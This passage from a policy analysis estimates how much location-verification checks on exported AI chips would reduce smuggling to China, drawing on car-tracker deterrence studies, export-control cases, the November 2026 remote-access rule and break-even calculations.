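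A convincing front takes more work for large orders. In a case that Grunewald and Fist describe, a Malaysian broker helped a Chinese company order about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. The broker helped set up a local shell company with a website and email address, and rented data-centre space to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect. In the Taiwanese case, the first delivery allegedly came 11 months after the first attempts to get a front company onto Nvidia's whitelist.

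This delay may matter more than the money. The next table assumes that a front company gets one shipment a month, and that the smuggler starts preparing a replacement company only when the seller cuts off the first one.

| Time needed to replace a front company | Shipments a year if *p* is 5% | Shipments a year if *p* is 25% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11.4 | 9.6 | 16% |
| 11 months | 7.7 | 3.2 | 59% |

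The same location check reduces smuggling almost four times as much when a new front company takes 11 months to prepare. Smugglers could weaken this effect by keeping several approved companies in reserve, so the 59% figure is optimistic. But each reserve company needs its own paperwork, premises and cover story, and a seller that finds one false customer can look for others with the same managers or funding.

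Sellers can also limit what a new front company earns before the first alarm. An order of seven top servers, the most that Nvidia's rules allow without an on-site check, would earn about $2 million at the profit per server alleged in Taiwan. That would easily pay for a shell company, but it would be a poor return on a year of preparation with bribes and a rented data centre. If the seller held back later orders until the first chips had responded to a location check, the smuggler would have to repeat the process to get seven more servers.

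### The check and the response to it

The value of *p* depends on whether the check raises an alarm and whether the seller acts on it. If the check flags 90% of diverted shipments, and sellers cut off 30% of the customers it flags, *p* is 27%. Improving the check to flag 99% would raise *p* to only about 30%. If the check still flagged 90% but sellers acted on 60% of alarms, *p* would be 54%.

These percentages are only examples, but they show why a check that smugglers can sometimes evade may still be useful. In Megaspeed's case, shipments continued despite official suspicion, so a more accurate alarm might not have helped much. Known weaknesses such as stolen keys would matter more once sellers routinely acted on alarms.

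Evasion also gets harder as the number of chips grows. FAI argues that location checks would therefore deter large data-centre projects most.

### How much more buyers could pay

Smugglers can pass some of their higher costs on to Chinese buyers. In the 4,800-chip deal, the smuggler paid about $37,500 per chip and charged about $48,000. With a 30% chance of losing the goods, the smuggler would have to charge about $54,000 to break even. With a 50% chance, the break-even price would be $75,000, 57% more than the buyer paid.

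Smugglers can more easily pass the cost of replacing front companies on to buyers. Suppose a convincing front costs $20 million. Spread over 20 shipments, that is $1 million each, and over four shipments it is $5 million each. The extra $4 million would add less than 2% to the price of a $230 million shipment, which buyers would hardly notice. A long interruption in supply would affect them more. Smugglers could not avoid one by paying more, because a seller that checks new companies properly takes time to approve them.

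Past prices suggest that many buyers would pay more. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and usually arrived within weeks. Wu and Olcott found a premium of about 50% on B200 servers in July 2025, and the B300 prices from 2026 imply about 80%. Some buyers kept buying as the premium rose, but the figures cover different chips at different times, so they do not show how much of the increase came from enforcement.

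Not all buyers are so determined. Chinese distributors told Wu and Olcott that sales of restricted chips fell noticeably in July 2025 after the United States said it would allow sales of the weaker H20 again. Higher prices should therefore drive some customers away, particularly those who can find computing power elsewhere. Nobody has measured how many would leave at a given price, so the model cannot predict how many chips smugglers would bring in if *p* rose.

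### More certain or more severe punishment

A government can increase a smuggler's expected loss by catching more smugglers or by punishing them more harshly. For someone indifferent to risk, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling the penalty. But Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally believed the chance of punishment mattered more than its severity. He cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that usually found the same. In his model, this means offenders like taking risks, at least within the range of punishments they face.

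A later study of car theft in Buenos Aires gives stronger evidence. After a terrorist attack on the city's main Jewish centre in July 1994, the government put police outside every Jewish institution around the clock. Because it chose those places for reasons unrelated to car theft, the study came close to an experiment. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) compared thefts before and after and found a large fall near the police, but no appreciable effect beyond the immediate area.

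Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, re-examined the data and pointed to police moving away from unprotected blocks and to crime shifting elsewhere. Either could have raised thefts on the original study's comparison blocks, which would make the police look more effective than they were. The original study still supports the idea that thieves respond to a visible risk of getting caught, but it is weak evidence that total theft fell.

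Chip smuggling already carries severe penalties under US law. Two other men charged in the Hao Global investigation face maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years, according to the US Department of Justice. Both had pleaded not guilty as of March 2026. Longer sentences would do little to deter a broker in Shenzhen who never expects to stand trial in the United States, but that broker would still face the threat of an account soon losing its supply.

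Personal punishment should deter employees of the companies that sell the servers more than it deters smugglers. One Supermicro employee in the Taiwanese case allegedly earned a bonus of about $84,000, while the smugglers made millions. If losing a career and going to prison is as bad as losing $1 million to such an employee, the bonus isn't worth the risk once the chance of getting caught passes about 8%, far below the smugglers' break-even points. A log of failed location checks would make it easier to find out which salesperson kept approving the orders.

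Rewards for informants could raise that chance further. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which senators introduced in April 2025, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that their information helps BIS collect. The maximum fine for the 74 Taiwanese servers that reached China would be roughly $80 million, so an informant could in theory earn at least $8 million, almost 100 times that employee's bonus. The informant would receive much less if the company responsible could not pay the fine. Erich Grunewald told The Wire China that someone reported the Hao Global scheme without such a reward.

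### Evidence from hidden car trackers

The best measurements of how tracking affects theft come from LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow the signal. The car has no sticker or other outward sign of LoJack, so a thief cannot tell which cars have the transmitter.

Ayres and Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), studied car theft in US cities as LoJack became available there. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) summarises the results:

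- Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars.
- They were three times as likely to make an arrest.
- After LoJack arrived, theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area.
- In central cities, every three devices prevented about one theft a year.

Other factors may also have contributed to the cities' total declines, so the estimate per device is more informative. It is striking because at most about 2% of cars had LoJack. Thieves had to treat every car as if it might have the device, and police used the signals to find workshops that broke up stolen cars for parts, shutting down 53 in Los Angeles alone.

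From 2002, Ford put LoJack trackers in all new cars of certain models in four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised which ones, so thieves knew which cars had trackers. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, compared thefts of these models with thefts of other models and thefts in other states. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 55%, but thefts in neighbouring states rose by nearly as many cars. The increase was proportionally largest for the same Ford models, which dealers there sold without LoJack.

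The published version of the study, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimated that theft risk fell by 48% and that 18% of the prevented thefts moved to unprotected cars of the same models in other states. These figures are much more favourable than the earlier ones, and they are the better guide. They imply that about four in five of the prevented thefts did not move to those unprotected cars, although thieves knew exactly which cars to avoid.

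Ping-based location verification looks more like the Mexican scheme than the American one. Smugglers can find out that Nvidia's tool does not cover A100s and that the Chip Security Act exempts chips sold inside the United States. They can also look for companies that are allowed to confirm their own inventories in writing. Some smuggling would therefore move to these gaps, as some car theft in Mexico moved to other states.

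The LoJack studies also suggest that even a small number of random inspections and hidden shipment trackers could have a wide effect, because smugglers can't avoid the risk by choosing a different product. In Mexico, the reduction in thefts stayed about the same even as the share of LoJack-equipped cars with active service fell from 100% to 40%, because thieves could not tell which owners had stopped paying.

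Location checks should deter smugglers less than LoJack deterred car thieves, unless sellers and investigators respond quickly when a chip fails to reply. According to LoJack, police recover 90% of stolen cars fitted with its device within 24 hours of the report. The thief loses the car and may go to prison. A missing reply from a chip does not, by itself, recover the chip or send the smuggler to prison.

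### Evidence from controls on traded goods

Controls on traded goods are a closer comparison to chip smuggling than the car studies, but their effects are not as well measured. US sanctions on Russia show how trade can reroute when punishment is unlikely. Grunewald and Fist cite a Nikkei Asia analysis of customs data in which shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. They say such trade rarely leads to penalties, largely because the companies involved are outside US jurisdiction. These were mostly ordinary chips, and Russian buyers could choose among many small suppliers. AI chips come from far fewer sellers, so cutting off a customer should be more effective.

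Nuclear inspections show how a determined government can get round a tracking system. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses inspectors, seals and cameras to check that countries' nuclear material is where they declared it to be. Avellar and Grunewald note that the agency at first concentrated on individual facilities, and that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later used a much broader range of information about each country.

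A chip registry would have an advantage over those early inspections. Iraq could hide activities it had never declared, but Nvidia or its manufacturer records every chip before anyone can smuggle it. An undeclared chip in China would therefore still leave a gap in some customer's records. That customer may be a front company that has already closed, so inspectors would also need to investigate the owners and payments behind it.

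### Buyers and sellers that US law does not reach

US authorities cannot shut down the final market for smuggled chips the way police shut down Los Angeles workshops that buy stolen cars, because selling the chips is legal in China. They therefore have to concentrate on purchases and shipments outside China.

The threat of losing access to US technology still affects some Chinese buyers. Wu and Olcott report that leading Chinese AI companies with global operations cannot order smuggled chips without breaking their own compliance rules, so independent data-centre operators buy the hardware and sell those companies computing services. This makes the trade less convenient, but the big companies may still use the chips. Companies on the Entity List have less to lose, because the United States has already cut them off from legal supply.

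State-backed buyers are the hardest to deter. A military laboratory may value a few dozen chips at far more than their price, and it does not have to make a profit from them. The Chinese universities and institutes that C4ADS identified could probably have paid several times the roughly $30,000 that each chip cost them.

But even a buyer that doesn't care about profit may need a middleman who does. In 2023 CNAS judged that independent entrepreneurs drove the trade more than sophisticated state-backed networks, although it expected more organised efforts later. The known diversion cases on Epoch AI's list still involved middlemen. Location checks could make those middlemen demand more money or give up, which would limit large purchases. If Chinese intelligence services began running the front companies themselves, they could accept losses that would bankrupt a private broker, and the profit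 model would no longer help much.

Checks are therefore likely to affect the total amount of smuggled computing power more than the military's access to a small number of chips. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that smuggling rings like Hsu's probably cannot supply the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that companies need to develop the most advanced AI models. But their chips could be useful to research institutes or military users who run simulations on smaller clusters.

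### Whether only honest companies bear the burden

Supporters of location verification think it can be useful without stopping every smuggler. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a method is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler can get round it. AI Frontiers makes a similar case and adds that early warnings would help BIS decide where to send its few investigators. Heim points out that eliminating smuggling would not be cost-effective for the government.

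Hoefer argues that the Chip Security Act would mostly burden responsible US companies, which would have to install unproven systems and report false alarms, while established smuggling networks already know how to hide their customers. He calls this "regulatory theater". Some people in the Chinese trade also doubt that tighter controls work. One data-centre operator told Wu and Olcott that the controls only create "inefficiency and huge profits for the risk-taking middlemen". Distributors expected new routes to replace closed ones, and said some supplies had already started arriving through Europe.

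But the participation of honest companies makes a missing reply useful. If almost every legitimate customer's chips reply, a customer whose chips do not reply stands out. Even on a generous estimate, the landmark network would cost $125 a year per chip, far less than the roughly $36,000 per chip that the Taiwanese scheme allegedly made. An honest owner would also have staff costs, but it would keep its access to new chips, which a smuggler could lose.

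Hoefer would be right if a failed check had no consequences, because honest companies would then pay for a system that smugglers could ignore. He would also be largely right if Commerce let high-risk buyers confirm their own inventories in writing, because smugglers could easily lie.

Hoefer prefers stricter vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and co-operation with allies. These measures would make location checks more effective. If better vetting meant that a smuggler needed 11 months to replace a front company instead of one, the same increase in *p* would reduce shipments by 59% instead of 16%. Location checks would also improve vetting, because a seller would learn within weeks which of its approved customers were fake.

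The more serious risk for honest companies is that a seller will wrongly cut them off. The 1/*p* formula applies to them too. If an honest customer had a 1% chance of losing its supply after each monthly shipment, it could expect about 100 shipments, or more than eight years' supply. At 5%, it could expect only 20, the same as the smuggler in the earlier example before checks improved. Sellers could avoid most of this harm by holding the next order until an inspector visits, and cutting the customer off only if the chips are missing.

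## Where Chinese buyers would turn instead

If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 and location checks stopped half of it, about 240,000 fewer smuggled H100e would reach China each year. China would lose less computing power than that if buyers found some elsewhere.

The gap would be small compared with China's existing supply. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly 1.2 million H100e abroad, about a fifth of China's supply. That implies a total of about 6 million, of which a gap of 240,000 would be 4%. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the Institute for Progress attributes about a fifth of China's supply to smuggled chips and nearly a quarter to rented ones.

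An alternative makes up for the loss of smuggled chips only if it gives China computing power it would not otherwise have had. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a buyer who switches to Huawei takes those chips from another Chinese buyer.

The table shows how much of each alternative China would need to replace 240,000 H100e. The figure for Huawei's Ascend 950 is based on a CNAS estimate that the chip is about half as powerful as an H100 (Heffernan 2026, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*).

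| Alternative | H100e each | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rental just under the new US licence threshold | 760 | About 320 separate data centres |
| H200 bought under licence | 1 | 240,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 0.5 | 480,000 |
| A100 smuggled | 0.32 | About 760,000 |
| B200 smuggled by a route the checks miss | 2.5 | 96,000 |

### Renting chips abroad

The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are usually in large clusters, which makes them especially useful for training. ChinaTalk estimates that they account for about a third of the computing power that China can use to train the most advanced models.

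Until November 2026, Chinese buyers could easily have rented chips to replace smuggled ones. Sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, that probably had Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October, almost three times the gap. In October, the Institute for Progress expected rented chips to grow from 24% of China's computing power at the end of 2026 to 31% a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

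Under a rule change the Commerce Department made on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies, or their foreign subsidiaries, access to more than about 760 H100e. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit covers access through middlemen, and that BIS adds together data centres that share work. A company therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting one training run between two buildings. If a data centre's operator will not identify its customers, the supplier has to resolve that warning sign before shipping.

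Data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That gives them until about 17 February 2027.

It is unclear whether BIS has the power to impose all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, and that BIS had supported a bill to change this. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not acted on it. BIS now maintains that supplying chips for such rentals has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Congress may settle the question soon, because the defence bill containing the Chip Security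 Act also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions on remote access.

The rule still lets Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to close that gap. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video in a feed. This exemption could be large, because DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The same chips could also train language models, and BIS would find it hard to detect this from outside.

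Even so, the rule already seems to be having an effect. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that banks and funds have delayed four data-centre loans worth $7.8 billion or added reviews to them. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly postponed model releases, and the region now has spare computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

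ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, the rule would set China's frontier computing back a little over a month for each 10% of the country's rented computing power it stops. A setback of six months, ChinaTalk's headline figure, would therefore require stopping roughly half.

For the US government, a rented chip is still much better than a smuggled one, because the owner can cut off the customer, while nobody in the United States can cut off access to a smuggled chip in China. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese technology group Tencent after US officials raised concerns. However, a customer may have copied a finished model to China before losing access.

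The rule could also create a new supply of chips to smuggle. If the Johor data centres lose their Chinese tenants in February and cannot replace them, they will have many idle chips that Chinese buyers would pay a premium for. A location check would work well in Johor because it is far from China. But the Chip Security Act would not initially cover chips already abroad, so Nvidia's own requirement for foreign cloud providers may matter more at first.

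### Licensed H200s

Licensed imports could fill the gap fastest, because many of the chips are already in Hong Kong. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were there awaiting Beijing's approval to enter mainland China, according to Reuters figures in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. That is two and a half times the gap. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

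Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export the H200 to China case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and a cap on shipments at half the volume shipped to US customers. Washington approved 10 buyers, but Beijing was reluctant to let the chips in. In May, Nvidia still had no revenue from H200 sales to China, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth*.

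Sales of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, then reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that she gave no reason.

It is unclear whether the halt also covers the chips in Hong Kong. At about $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $18 billion, several times the sales Nvidia reported for that quarter, so most of them may still belong to Nvidia or its suppliers, who could send them elsewhere.

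If the chips are available, Beijing largely decides whether Chinese companies can buy them legally. It has restricted imports to help Chinese chipmakers, and smuggling makes that policy easier to sustain because companies that badly need Nvidia chips can get some anyway. Less smuggling might persuade Beijing to let more H200s in.

The United States has more information about a licensed sale than a smuggled one, because it knows the buyer and the quantity. It can also refuse the buyer's next order if the buyer breaks the license conditions. But once the licensed chips are in China, it has little more power over them than over smuggled ones.

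### Chips made in China

Chinese companies can legally buy domestic AI chips, and Beijing encourages them to. Huawei supplied about a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, roughly double its share two years earlier, according to the Chinese broker Everbright Securities, cited by Hindustan Times. The bank UBS expects domestic chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But their share could rise because imports fall, so the forecast does not mean that China will have as much computing power as it would with Nvidia's chips.

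Output of Huawei's Ascend chips is hard to raise quickly. SMIC makes their processors, and only about 26% of the chips it produces on its 7-nanometre process work, according to a CNAS estimate cited by Heffernan. TSMC's figure is about 90%. If SMIC matched that, it would get more than three times as many working chips from the same amount of silicon.

Huawei would then need more high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, and that is already its main bottleneck. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing one generation of it, HBM3, but only a fifth of the output is usable.

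The size of China's data centres reflects these limits. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Domestic chips are unlikely to replace many smuggled ones in the next year, though that could change considerably by 2028. Huawei and SMIC are already trying to expand as fast as they can, so losing some smuggled chips would mostly make buyers compete harder for the same output. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance get the best domestic chips first, which leaves fewer for smaller developers.

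Foreign factories make some of the chips that Chinese companies design. The November rule restricted this supply too, by closing an exemption that had let foundries make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. ChinaTalk reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to customers including ByteDance and Baidu.

A shift to domestic chips would leave the United States with the least control over how China uses its computing power. American companies have no sales records for Huawei's Ascend chips, and landmark servers will not ping them to check their location. The United States can restrict the equipment and memory used to make these chips, but it cannot cut off access to the finished chips.

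### Smuggling that the checks miss

Smugglers could also keep supplying Nvidia chips through routes the checks don't cover. Old A100s are a poor substitute, because it takes about eight of them to match one B200. The more serious gap is that smugglers could buy new chips inside the United States, where the Chip Security Act would not apply.

To fill the whole gap through US front companies, smugglers would need 96,000 B200s a year, a much larger scale than in any known case. Even the Supermicro case involved only about 80,000 chips over two years. But front companies could probably replace part of the lost supply within months, using brokers and freight companies that already know the trade.

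Some traders are preparing for tougher enforcement. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that middlemen in China's grey market began stockpiling restricted chips in November. Stockpiles can supply buyers while smugglers set up new routes, so sales inside China might not fall until some time after shipments do.

The US government would know least about these chips while they were in transit, since no seller would be waiting for a reply from abroad. Under the November rule, exporters that use the licence exemption for US-headquartered companies in Malaysia and the other four listed countries must now report each transaction to BIS monthly, with the product, quantity, destination and end users. An inspector could use those reports to choose sites to visit, but they would not cover a chip that someone bought in Texas and shipped abroad as an adapter.

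### Whether Washington still wants to restrict China

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only while Washington cares about restricting China's access to chips. He warned, "That context may not exist for much longer." At the time, the White House was relaxing controls on some Nvidia chips to protect the company's market share.

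For about a year, events supported him, most clearly when President Trump approved H200 sales. But Blackwell chips remained banned, so there were still chips that people could smuggle and that location checks could help protect.

Policy has since reversed and become stricter. Within a few weeks of the Megaspeed scandal, the government restricted remote access and Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments. Congressional leaders agreed to put three chip bills into the defence package. Eastland reports that these are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the Match Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

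The change may not last. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the remote-access rule, but Commerce has to enforce it, and critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling action on diversion. Trump helped bring Jensen Huang back to Nvidia 11 days after Huang resigned. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds think a middle path is more likely than either bargaining with China over the controls or enforcing them firmly.

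The timing means Winter-Levy could still be right. If the defence bill became law in late December 2026 and the Blackwell ban ran for the minimum 18 months from that date, the ban could end in June 2028, only six months after Commerce's final rule on location checks was due. If the government then allowed Blackwell sales to China, it would no longer need much of the location-checking system it had just built.

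### Whether verification would allow more exports

Supporters of verification respond that it could allow more exports, which also appeals to people who want Nvidia to sell more. The United States restricts chip sales to countries such as Malaysia mainly because some of the chips end up in China. If the US government could confirm that chips stayed in Malaysia, it could approve more sales there.

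This argument matters in practice because most buyers in the five listed countries now need a licence under the November rule. According to National Law Review, BIS will consider how well each country enforces export controls and co-operates with US investigators. A Malaysian cloud company whose earlier chips had responded to every check could offer better evidence than a signed promise. Nvidia seems to see the connection. Moran reports that the plan it announced on 30 November combined mandatory location checks for some foreign customers with support for giving the United States and its allies priority access to its chips.

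The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress expects no effect on total revenue, because Nvidia has a backlog of other orders. If she is right, extra licences would matter more to data-centre operators in Southeast Asia than to Nvidia, at least for now.

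This only partly answers Winter-Levy. If Washington stopped caring whether China got the chips, it would have little reason to restrict exports to Malaysia and could approve them without any checks. The argument is strongest under Rhodium's middle path, in which the government wants chips sold widely but the best ones kept out of China.

More exports could also mean more smuggling. If the United States exported 1 million chips and 4% went on to China, 40,000 would end up there. If verification halved the rate to 2% but exports tripled, the number would rise to 60,000. To avoid this, BIS would need to let each customer buy more chips only as its earlier deliveries passed their checks.

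Location checks also would not help every applicant, because a licence now depends as much on who uses a chip as on where it is. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have about as much computing power as China's whole rented supply. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

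## What can be decided without knowing the size of the market

Nobody can estimate the number of chips that location checks would keep out of China without knowing how many chips smugglers bring in now. The percentage of smuggling that the checks would stop is easier to estimate, because it depends mainly on how they work and how people respond to them.

### The effect as a product

The yearly reduction is five numbers multiplied together:

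reduction in chips smuggled = yearly smuggling × share covered × share revealed × share cut off × share not displaced

The percentages below are illustrations, not estimates:

- **Covered, 70%:** the share of smuggled chips that come from sales subject to a location check.
- **Revealed, 60%:** the share of that covered smuggling that the check brings to the seller's notice.
- **Cut off, 50%:** the share of the revealed smuggling that ends because the seller refuses further orders.
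- **Not displaced, 60%:** the share of the stopped smuggling that does not resume by another route.

Multiplying the four factors gives a reduction in smuggling of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12.6%, or about 13%. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 110,000 to 751,000. The reduction would therefore be about 35,000 chips at the median, 14,000 at the low end and 95,000 at the high end. The number of chips varies almost sevenfold across the interval, although the percentage stays the same.

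The formula slightly overstates the effect of a cut-off, which stops only later deliveries. If a customer orders every month and the seller cuts it off after two deliveries, the cut-off prevents ten of the year's twelve deliveries, and the 12.6% falls to 10.5%. But the formula also leaves out smugglers who give up before they try. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers who studied location checks, told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but how much is "unknowable".

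Displacement here means only smuggling by other routes, not renting chips abroad or buying Chinese ones.

### When the percentage depends on the volume

A larger trade could overwhelm the people who follow up alarms. Suppose sellers and BIS can stop the smuggling of at most 60,000 chips a year. That is just enough at Epoch AI's median estimate, where the checks would reveal about 118,000 chips and cut-offs would stop half of them. At the high end of the estimate, the checks would reveal 315,000 chips, but cut-offs would still stop only 60,000. Because some smuggling would shift elsewhere, the total would fall by only 36,000 chips, or less than 5%.

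This limit matters less if the trade grows through bigger orders, because investigating a customer with 50,000 missing chips doesn't necessarily take ten times as long as investigating one with 5,000.

A high total could also mean that many smugglers use routes the checks don't cover. Suppose 110,000 chips a year go through ordinary foreign customers, where coverage is 70%, and the other 641,000 in the high estimate go through routes where coverage is 20%. Average coverage would be 27%, and smuggling would again fall by about 5%, or 37,000 chips. In both examples, smuggling falls by much less than 13%, but the checks stop at least as many chips as they do at the median.

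### Which factor matters most

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the most important factor is the one with the widest plausible range. The table shows the result of changing one factor at a time, over a range set by judgement, while the others stay at their original values.

| Factor | Original value | Range | Fall in smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 70% | 20% to 90% | 3.6% to 16.2% |
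| Revealed | 60% | 40% to 90% | 8.4% to 18.9% |
| Cut off | 50% | 10% to 90% | 2.5% to 22.7% |
| Not displaced | 60% | 20% to 80% | 4.2% to 16.8% |

The seller's response has the largest effect. The cut-off share could be 10% if sellers accepted almost any excuse for missing chips, while 90% would probably require them to hold the next delivery automatically. Coverage could be as low as 20% if only specialised foreign cloud providers had to use the checks. The best value for displacement, 80%, is close to the result of the Mexican car-tracker study.

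Smuggling would fall by less than 0.2% with every factor at its lowest value and by 58% with every factor at its highest. The design and enforcement of the checks are therefore a much larger source of uncertainty than the size of the trade.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than network checks. Policymakers can use this result without knowing which scenario is right, as long as the real world falls within the range CSET simulated. But the simulations compared only detection, so the result does not show how much smuggling would stop.

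### The break-even volume

The number of chips stopped depends on how many are smuggled, so if few enough are smuggled, the checks would not be worth their cost. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost up to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. Adding $15 million for 1,000 inspections and an assumed $50,000 of staff time at each of 1,000 data centres brings the yearly total to about $77.5 million.

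The value of keeping a chip out of China is harder to estimate. The H200 policy offers a rough guide, because the US government agreed to let H200s be sold to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. On the same terms, a B300 sold at the US price of about $69,000 would bring the government about $17,000. The government has still kept the B300 off the Chinese market, which suggests it values keeping one out at $17,000 or more. It may have had other reasons, so the table also includes lower values.

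break-even volume = yearly cost ÷ (percentage fall × value of keeping out one chip)

| Value of keeping out one chip | Break-even volume if smuggling falls 12.6% | Break-even volume if smuggling falls 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 615,000 chips a year | 3.1 million |
| $5,000 | 123,000 | 615,000 |
| $17,000 | 36,000 | 181,000 |

At $17,000 per chip, checks that cut smuggling by 12.6% would be worth their cost at any smuggling volume in Epoch AI's interval. If sellers acted on so few alarms that smuggling fell by only 2.5%, the break-even volume would be inside the interval, and whether the checks were worth their cost would depend on the true volume.

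Prosecutors say the $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro indictment went to China within a few weeks. Those servers would have held about 16,000 chips. The Vanguard USA reports that Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor", but even if that meant 10,000 chips a year, this one case would exceed it. At 10,000 a year, the checks would stop about 1,260 chips at a cost of more than $61,000 each, which is hard to justify on these figures.

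Lost sales could matter much more than the cost of servers and inspectors. At Epoch AI's median, stopping 35,000 chips at $17,000 each would be worth about $600 million a year. The checks would not be worthwhile if they also cost US companies more than about $520 million a year in lost profit, and nobody has published an estimate of that loss. Fines could offset some of the cost. Grunewald and Fist say each documented smuggling case from 2024 could have led to penalties of more than $200 million. If BIS could collect it, one such fine would pay for the checks for over two years.

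### How many chips an inspector has to check

Location checks can also provide the data that the smuggling estimates lack, and this doesn't require finding every chip. If a share *f* of a customer's chips is missing and an inspector picks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of a customer's chips are missing, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. If 10% are missing, checking 29 chips is enough for the same chance, and if half are missing, five are enough. A sample of 300 works about equally well for a customer with 10,000 chips and one with 80,000. If all 300 are there, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the customer's chips are missing.

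The formula assumes that the inspector, not the customer, chooses which chips to inspect. ChinaTalk's *how to enforce the chip ban* proposes random sampling of this kind, in which BIS would use a sales register to check that the registered owner still had each sampled chip.

Sampling could narrow the national estimates too. Suppose auditors picked 1,000 chips from worldwide sales, weighted by computing power, and could not find 30 of them. The missing share would be 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. If the world has roughly 22 million H100e, between 430,000 and 890,000 would be missing. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, compared with more than five times for Epoch AI's interval.

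The auditors should pick each chip from a different order, so that one large diversion does not distort the result. They would also need access to sales inside the United States, which the Chip Security Act exempts. Even then, the result would probably overstate smuggling into China, because some of the missing chips would be elsewhere.

### What reports from every chip would reveal

If every covered chip had to report, a regulator could subtract the number that replied from the number sold. If companies had exported 1 million covered chips and 970,000 replied, smugglers could have taken at most 30,000, assuming no keys were stolen.

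The 30,000 silent chips are only an upper limit on smuggling from these sales, because some chips are silent for other reasons. Inspectors could look for 500 of them, chosen at random. If they found 200 at the declared sites, about 60% of the silent chips, or 18,000, would be unaccounted for, with a margin of error of about 1,300. Without the inspections, the regulator would not know whether the number smuggled was close to zero or close to 30,000.

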